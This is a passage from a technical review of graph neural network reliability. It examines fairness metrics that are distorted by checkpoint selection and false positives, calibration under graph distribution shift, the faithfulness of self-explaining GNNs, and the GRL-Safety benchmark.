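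Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of the stopping rule by running NIFTY with a GCN on the German dataset under three rules from earlier papers. The opportunity gap is the difference between groups in the share of people with positive labels who are predicted positive. Several papers abbreviate it as EO, which also stands for the equalised odds gap, but the opportunity gap leaves out everyone with a negative label. The last column is calculated from the published accuracy $a$ and F1 score $F$, because true positives make up $F(1-a)/(2-2F)$ of all predictions and true negatives make up the rest of the accuracy.

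| Checkpoint chosen | Accuracy | Parity gap | Opportunity gap | True negatives (share of all people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairest above a minimum accuracy and ROC-AUC | 69.2 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2% |
| Lowest validation loss | 69.2 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 6% |
| Highest validation ROC-AUC | 61.6 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 20% |

The parity gap varies by a factor of three with no change in the method. One earlier comparison even used different rules to select checkpoints for different methods. Qian and colleagues propose a common rule, which picks the checkpoint with the smallest gaps among those that reach at least 90% of the best validation accuracy, ROC-AUC and F1.

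The fairest checkpoint looks fair mostly because it approves almost everyone. About 30% of the people in the German dataset have bad credit, but the last column shows that this checkpoint correctly identifies only 2% of all people as bad risks.

### Low gaps with many false positives

*FairGSE* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in several fairness methods. On the Credit dataset, FairSIN had small gaps but a false positive rate close to 100%, so it gave a positive prediction to nearly everyone whose true label was negative. If a network gives everyone a positive prediction, both groups have the same share of positive predictions and the same accuracy for each true label, so the parity, opportunity and equalised odds gaps are all zero.

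Accuracy doesn't necessarily reveal this either. In Credit, 78% of people have the positive label, so a constant prediction would be more accurate than all four networks that Qian and colleagues tested on it. The combined score used to rank FatraGNN and its competitors has the same weakness. If 75% of labels are positive, a constant prediction scores 75 + 50 − 0 − 0 = 125 per graph, while the GCN averages 122.4 on the credit communities.

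Ye and colleagues' method, FairGSE, learns a weight between 0 and 1 for every edge to maximise the graph's structural entropy $H$. $H$ is high when people within each group have similar total edge weights and many edges run between the groups. Similar total edge weights are meant to give people with negative labels enough information from their neighbours, and edges between groups are meant to make the groups harder to tell apart. A contrastive loss keeps the reweighted graph close to the original. In their experiments, FairGSE's false positive rate was 39% lower than that of leading fairness methods, with similar fairness gaps.

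The theory behind it is weaker than the experiments. Ye and colleagues prove that the parity and opportunity gaps are at most

$$\sqrt{2\,(H^{\max}-H)}$$

For a graph of $n$ nodes, $H$ cannot exceed $\log_2 n$, but the paper's formula for $H^{\max}$ gives $\log_2 n+1$ if the two groups are equally large. The bound is then at least $\sqrt2$, or 141 percentage points, which is more than the largest possible gap of 100.

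Li and colleagues' tables don't include false positive rates, so some of FatraGNN's small gaps on the credit data could come from predicting the same class for nearly everyone. On the first of the four test graphs, all ten methods have accuracies between 75.7% and 77.5%, close to what a constant prediction would achieve on the complete dataset. FatraGNN's ROC-AUC of 65.4 there shows that its scores contain some information about risk, but a network can rank people reasonably well and still put nearly all of them on the same side of the threshold.

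## Can its confidence and explanations be trusted on shifted graphs?

A bank that uses a GNN to assess borrowers may also want to know the network's confidence in each prediction. A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the borrowers it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups predictions by confidence and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the groups. Suppose a network makes 100 predictions at 80% confidence, of which 70 are right, and 100 at 60% confidence, of which 60 are right. The differences are 10 and 0 percentage points, so the ECE is 0.05.

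### How a shift breaks calibration

Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, derives a condition for graphs with two equally common classes. Each node's feature is $r$ or $-r$, depending on its class, plus random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The network averages the features of a node's neighbours and multiplies the result by a weight. The sign of this score gives the predicted class, and its size $t$ gives the confidence, $\mathrm{sigmoid}(t)$. The weight makes the network calibrated on the training graph. On a new graph, predictions with a score of size $t$ are right with probability $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\kappa t)$, where

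$$\kappa=\frac{(2h_t-1)\,\big(1+4h_s(1-h_s)\rho\big)}{(2h_s-1)\,\big(1+4h_t(1-h_t)\rho\big)}$$

Here $h_s$ and $h_t$ are the shares of links that join nodes of the same class in the training and test graphs, and $\rho=r^2/\sigma^2$ measures how clearly the features show the class. The network is over-confident if $\kappa$ is below 1 and under-confident if it is above 1. The next table applies the theory to a network trained with $h_s=0.8$, $\rho=1$ and ten neighbours per node.

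| New graph | $\kappa$ | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of predictions made at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 1 | 93% | 90% |
| More same-class links ($h_t=0.9$) | 1.61 | 98% | 97% |
| Fewer same-class links ($h_t=0.7$) | 0.59 | 82% | 79% |
| Far fewer same-class links ($h_t=0.6$) | 0.28 | 67% | 65% |
| Same links, twice the noise variance | 0.62 | 88% | 80% |

Accuracy and calibration don't always get worse together. Both get worse when same-class links become rarer or the features noisier. When same-class links become more common, accuracy improves, but the network's confidence is too low.

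Calibration is also easier to repair. Dividing every score by a "temperature" of $1/\kappa$ restores it without changing any predicted class. With $h_t=0.6$, a temperature of about 3.6 would correct the confidence but leave the accuracy at 67%. Below $h_t=0.5$, $\kappa$ is negative, so the network is wrong more often when it is more confident, and no positive temperature can fix that.

In the derivation, $\kappa$ is proportional to a node's degree, so halving the number of neighbours halves $\kappa$. Bahi's statement that $\kappa$ does not depend on the number of neighbours therefore holds only if nodes in the training and test graphs have the same number of neighbours. Nodes within one graph usually differ in degree too, so a single temperature is usually only a compromise between them.

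The formula works well on artificial graphs that fit the assumptions. As the share of same-class links moved away from its training value, the ECE rose from 0.004 to as much as 0.25, and the best temperature brought it back to 0.02 or less. The predicted temperatures differed from the best ones by 0.11 on average.

Finding the temperature for a real graph is harder, because it requires knowing how accurate the network is on that graph. Bahi's method, STAC, estimates this accuracy without labels, using the network's confidence and how often its predictions change when the input changes slightly. It then picks the temperature at which average confidence equals the estimated accuracy. The table gives the ECE on five real graphs after Bahi added noise to the features.

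| Graph | Same-class links | No correction | Temperature from training graph | STAC | Temperature from test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| roman-empire | 5% | 0.145 | 0.206 | 0.200 | 0.022 |
| amazon-ratings | 38% | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.432 | 0.024 |
| tolokers | 59% | 0.132 | 0.052 | 0.168 | 0.015 |
| minesweeper | 68% | 0.123 | 0.072 | 0.128 | 0.020 |
| questions | 84% | 0.024 | 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.007 |

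A single temperature is enough on every graph if it is fitted to the test labels, which a user would not have. Bahi acknowledges that STAC is unreliable, but this understates the results in the table, where STAC did worse than no correction on all five graphs. On amazon-ratings, it estimated an accuracy of 81% when the true figure was 38%. A temperature fitted on the training graph helped on four of the five graphs, although in theory it should fail under shift.

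These experiments used simple classifiers on precomputed neighbour averages, so they provide little evidence about deeper GNNs. They do support the prediction that noise shifts a network towards over-confidence. On roman-empire, confidence went from 7 points below accuracy to 57 points above it as the noise grew.

A single temperature also cannot help a user tell correct predictions from wrong ones. When Bahi added strong noise to a random half of the nodes, the correction did not change how well the network's confidence separated the two. It also would not fix the problem Bazhenov and colleagues found under their density shift, where networks' confidence was often no lower on unfamiliar nodes. Whether invariant learning improves calibration is unknown. Bahi points out that the work on accuracy under graph shift, including EERM, did not evaluate calibration.

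### Right predictions from the wrong subgraph

A borrower whom the bank refuses may ask for the reason. Methods such as DIR and GSAT seem to provide one, because they select a subgraph and predict from it. But the subgraph may not be the part that determines the label, and it may not be what the prediction depends on either. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what the prediction depends on. In the motif problem, there are four possibilities:

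| Selected subgraph | Prediction depends on | Is the subgraph the true cause of the label? | Is it faithful? | Accuracy once motif and base are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif | Motif | Yes | Yes | High |
| Base | Base | No | Yes | One third |
| Motif | Base | Yes | No | One third |
| Base | Motif | No | No | High |

As long as nearly every house appears with a wheel, all four networks are almost always right, so accuracy on familiar data can't distinguish them.

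The two unfaithful cases can occur because the network that selects the subgraph takes the whole graph as input. For example, it could detect a house and then keep one particular edge of the base as a code for "house", which the second network learns to associate with that label. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that many self-explaining GNNs can reach the lowest possible error with explanations unrelated to how they infer the label. Such explanations can arise naturally, and an attacker can plant them to hide the use of a sensitive attribute. Most measures of faithfulness can miss them. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023) had already found that faithfulness varied greatly between datasets.

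The most important case for generalisation is when the network selects the motif but relies on the base. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) shows that a network that recognises the invariant subgraph is not itself invariant unless that subgraph is also faithful.

By contrast, an explanation that selects the base can be useful if the network relies on it, because the explanation then exposes the shortcut. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* (2026) found that, for a GIN trained on the artificial dataset BAMultiShapes, explanations closer to the motifs a person would expect were less faithful to the network.

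Chen, Bian and colleagues (2024), in *How Interpretable Are Interpretable Graph Neural Networks?*, trace some unfaithfulness to how these methods use their edge scores. In theory, the scores are probabilities and the prediction is an average over all possible subgraphs, but in practice the second GNN receives a single graph with the scores as edge weights.

The results differ with two or more rounds of message passing. Suppose the edge between a and b has a score of 0.5. After two rounds, part of a's own feature has travelled to b and back. Half of the possible subgraphs contain the edge and pass this part on in full, and the other half block it, so its average weight is 0.5. With a fixed edge weight of 0.5, the network halves this part each time it crosses the edge, so its weight is 0.25.

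Chen and colleagues measured the consequences by replacing the edge scores with random ones and recording how much the prediction changed. GSAT's predictions changed two to three times less than those of a simulated version that averages over sampled subgraphs, which suggests that they depend less on the selected edges than they should. The test is imperfect because an unstable network would also react strongly to random scores.

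The proposed method, GMT, has two versions. GMT-lin uses the edge weights in only one round of message passing. GMT-sam averages over sampled subgraphs during training, then freezes the part that selects edges and trains a new classifier on its output.

*Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) leaves GSAT's training unchanged and applies its edge selector repeatedly. Each round weights the graph by the previous round's scores, scores the edges again, and multiplies the new scores by the old ones. An edge that scores 0.9 twice ends up with 0.81, and one that scores 0.3 twice ends up with 0.09.

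Both studies used Spurious-Motif, where the true motif is known. The table gives results at $b=0.9$, where motif and base are most strongly paired. "Edge ranking" is the ROC-AUC (×100) for ranking motif edges above other edges.

| Study | Network | Method | Edge ranking | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GIN | GSAT | 65.3 | 45.4 |
| | | GMT-lin | 80.6 | 46.2 |
| | | GMT-sam, original classifier | 73.5 | 46.8 |
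| | | GMT-sam, new classifier | 73.5 | 55.8 |
| | PNA | Ordinary training | – | 61.4 |
| | | GSAT | 80.7 | 51.5 |
| | | GMT-sam, new classifier | 85.3 | 67.9 |
| Cai and colleagues | GIN | GSAT | 72.0 | 44.2 |
| | | GSAT with repeated scoring | 80.5 | 44.0 |

Both studies confirm Miao and colleagues' finding that better explanations don't guarantee better predictions. Repeated scoring improved the edge ranking by more than eight points without improving accuracy. GMT-sam's new classifier raised accuracy by nine points using the same edge scores. GMT-lin ranks edges better than GMT-sam but is almost ten points less accurate.

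With PNA and $b=0.9$, Cai and colleagues also saw accuracy rise sharply in the fourth round of scoring while the edge ranking got worse. They suggest that the network concentrates on fewer edges, which can help prediction but lowers a measure that covers all motif edges. They write that repeated scoring consistently improves accuracy across most settings, but in their main table it does so in only three of six cases.

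Explanations can be poor even when the ranking score is fairly high. With GIN and GSAT at $b=0.9$, Chen and colleagues found that only 35% of the five highest-scoring edges belonged to the motif, so a user looking at those edges would mostly see parts of the base, even when the prediction was right. *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs* reports that explanations are also inconsistent when a network is retrained with different random seeds, because the methods do too little to keep subgraphs concise. Combining several networks reduces the problem.

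### Several kinds of reliability in one benchmark

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning*, test whether methods that are reliable in one way are also reliable in others. Their benchmark, GRL-Safety, compares 12 methods on 25 datasets and covers corrupted data, OOD generalisation, class imbalance, fairness and explanations, but not calibration. Two of the methods, DeepWalk and Node2vec, use only the links. GCN, GAT and GraphSAGE are GNNs trained in the ordinary way, and BGRL and GraphMAE are first trained on unlabelled graphs. The other five (GFT, GIT, UniGraph2, OFA and LLaGA) are graph foundation models, which are trained in advance on many kinds of graphs so that one model can serve different tasks. The benchmark includes no invariant learning method.

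There are four kinds of OOD test. In the degree test, the methods train on the 60% of nodes with the most links and predict the 20% with the fewest. In the time test, they train on arXiv papers from 2010 or earlier and predict those from 2017 onwards. The molecular test compares random and scaffold splits. In the knowledge graph test, the methods predict missing facts about entities held out of training. They are scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

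| Test | Best method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Degree, six datasets | GraphMAE | Accuracy falls by 6.8 points on average |
| Time, arXiv | OFA | Accuracy falls by 9.6 points |
| Scaffold, BACE | GraphSAGE | ROC-AUC falls by 9.7 points |
| Scaffold, Tox21 | UniGraph2 | ROC-AUC falls by 5.4 points |
| Unseen entities, WN18RR | BGRL | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.231 |
| Unseen entities, FB15K237 | OFA | Mean reciprocal rank of 0.186 |

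The ranking of methods varies across these tests. Some of the variation could be chance, since all ten methods tested on Tox21 lose between 5.4 and 7.5 points. The reversal on knowledge graphs is much larger, with BGRL's score dropping to 0.088 on FB15K237 and OFA's only 0.075 on WN18RR.

The model whose score drops least does not always score best on shifted graphs. On BACE, GraphSAGE has the smallest drop, but its ROC-AUC on new scaffolds is 56.9, compared with 66.6 for OFA, which loses 17.3 points. The "unseen" entities also may not be new to every method, because BGRL, GraphMAE and the foundation models all pretrain on a collection that includes both knowledge graphs. Guo and colleagues describe holding the entities out only from the later training.

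GRL-Safety measures fairness separately, on ordinary splits, so its results do not show whether a method that is fair on one graph stays fair on a shifted one. One fairness test compares accuracy on the 20% of test nodes with the most links against accuracy on the 20% with the fewest. Most methods do better on well-connected nodes. The method with the smallest gap differs across the four main datasets: UniGraph2 on Cora, BGRL on PubMed, OFA on WikiCS and LLaGA on ElePhoto.

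In the other fairness test, methods predict which crowdworkers get banned, with education as the sensitive attribute. Of the eight methods with results, BGRL has the highest ROC-AUC, 80.4, but also the largest demographic parity gap, 9.7 points. GraphMAE has the smallest gap, 1.1 points, and the lowest ROC-AUC, 68.9. But how well GraphMAE ranks workers within each group differs by 11.7 points between the two groups, compared with 8.3 for BGRL. GraphMAE's parity gap could also be small because it flags hardly anyone.

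The explanation test uses ordinary splits too. It removes the 10% of nearby edges that seem most important to a prediction, based on the network's gradients, and checks whether they matter more than randomly chosen edges. GFT has the best average, 31.3 points above random, followed by GraphSAGE with 27.2 and GIT with 24.3. The other five methods that can be tested this way score 14 or less. GFT does not lead on fairness, though. On WikiCS, it is 14.6 points less accurate for the nodes with the fewest links than for those with the most.
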